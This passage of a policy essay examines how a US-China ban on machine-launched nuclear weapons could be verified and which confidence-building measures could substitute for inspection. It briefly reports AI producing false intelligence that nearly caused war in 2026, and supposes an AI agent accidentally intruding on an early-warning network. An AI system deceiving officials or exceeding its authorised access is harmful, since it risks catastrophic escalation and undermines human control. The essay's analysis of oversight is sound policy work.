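The lack of verification is also a weaker objection to a ban on machine launch than to a limit on missiles. A country that secretly builds extra missiles gains an advantage over one that keeps its promise, but one that secretly automates its retaliation gains little against an opponent that never planned to attack, and it takes on a risk of accidental war. The United States has submarines that would probably survive a first strike, so it would lose little by banning machine launch even if China or Russia cheated. It would still be at risk from accidents in their systems, so it would want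 to know what they had built.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, relied on objects that inspectors could count. Satellites can photograph silos, bombers and submarines in port. The treaty also required regular exchanges of data and allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. A missile found where the data showed none would have been evidence of cheating, and a forbidden missile would have had to be built in a factory and hidden in a large building.

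An automatic launch program needs none of this. It can run on the computers that already carry messages from commanders to crews, so a satellite photograph of a command post would look the same with or without it. A few lines of code could determine whether the system waits for a person, and an engineer could remove them before an inspection and restore them within minutes afterwards.

Inspectors would also have to show that no automatic launch route exists. Finding a console where an officer approves launches would show only that a human route exists. Suppose a command network has 500 computers, five of them hold hidden launch code, and inspectors examine twenty at random. They would have about an 18 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. That assumes they would recognize the code, that the host had shown them all 500 computers, and that nobody had removed the code beforehand.

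Cryptography solves part of this problem. Inspectors could approve a version of the software, record its fingerprint (a number that changes if anyone alters the program), and check on a later visit that it still matched. But someone would first have to read the program and confirm that it waits for a human decision, and the host would have to prove that the approved copy was the one in use. If the program included a trained neural network, inspectors could not determine how it would respond to every warning, even with a complete copy.

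The host has a good reason to refuse such access even if it has nothing to hide. Inspectors who saw a nuclear command system in detail would learn where it is vulnerable, and a rival could use that knowledge to block or forge a launch order. An inspection meant to reassure both sides could make each more afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, and that fear makes automatic launch attractive.

Nuclear states have made a similar promise before. In 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, and the five-power statement of 2022 repeated the pledge. Because targeting is a computer setting, neither side can check it from outside, and crews can restore the old targets quickly. The pledge has some value, since a missile launched by accident may fall in the ocean, but military planners would not assume that the other side was keeping it.

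### Substitutes for inspection

War on the Rocks argues that the US-China arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand and communicate with each other. These measures have no enforcement and usually no verification. The model is the Washington-Moscow hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972, they also agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

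**Exchanges of doctrine** would be the easiest measure. Without showing any code, American and Chinese officers could explain which steps require a person to act, what happens if communications with the leadership fail, and whether anyone can arm a launch in advance. A government could lie, but the lie would have to match its exercises, its training manuals and whatever defectors and intercepted messages revealed. War on the Rocks argues that once two countries have shared expectations, a departure from them can serve as an early warning.

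The two countries would also need to agree on terms. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the features of an unacceptable system, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. A retaliation system that sensors trigger but an officer can switch off would lack that feature, yet it would fail the 2023 bill's test of human control. A useful definition would have to settle that case explicitly, for instance by requiring a human decision after the warning arrives. The Senate committee's draft leaves the same question open, so Congress could help American negotiators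 by answering it first.

Jiang also wants explicit limits barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network. Both take part in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that helps inform official talks, though neither government has endorsed their proposals. Sisson's rule would be somewhat easier to monitor than a ban on machine launch, because the victim of a cyberattack may detect it. But the victim might not know whether a person had ordered the attack.

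That uncertainty is the main reason for **notification of incidents**. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's warning network, officials there might have only minutes to decide whether an attack had begun. An immediate message could help, particularly if the sender identified the machines involved and the intrusion stopped when the sender promised it would. A denial alone would help much less, since a real attacker would send one too. According to War on the Rocks, AI produced false intelligence that brought Washington and Beijing close to war in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. A channel between the two militaries could help expose such an error if each side were willing to answer questions about its own forces.

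In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Sisson said in the same article that incidents affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The threshold would be hard to set for military systems. A government might report a runaway commercial model but hide a fault in its early-warning software, even though the fault would matter far more to the other side.

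The defense ministries have a separate channel, the Crisis Communication and Crisis Prevention Working Group, which met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon announced no specific agreements. This group looks better placed than the Bessent-He dialogue to discuss launch procedures, but Beijing has cut such contacts before. It suspended the military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and use remained limited after the two sides restored it in November 2023. If Beijing cut contact again during a political dispute, the two sides would lose the channel when they were most likely to believe a false alarm.
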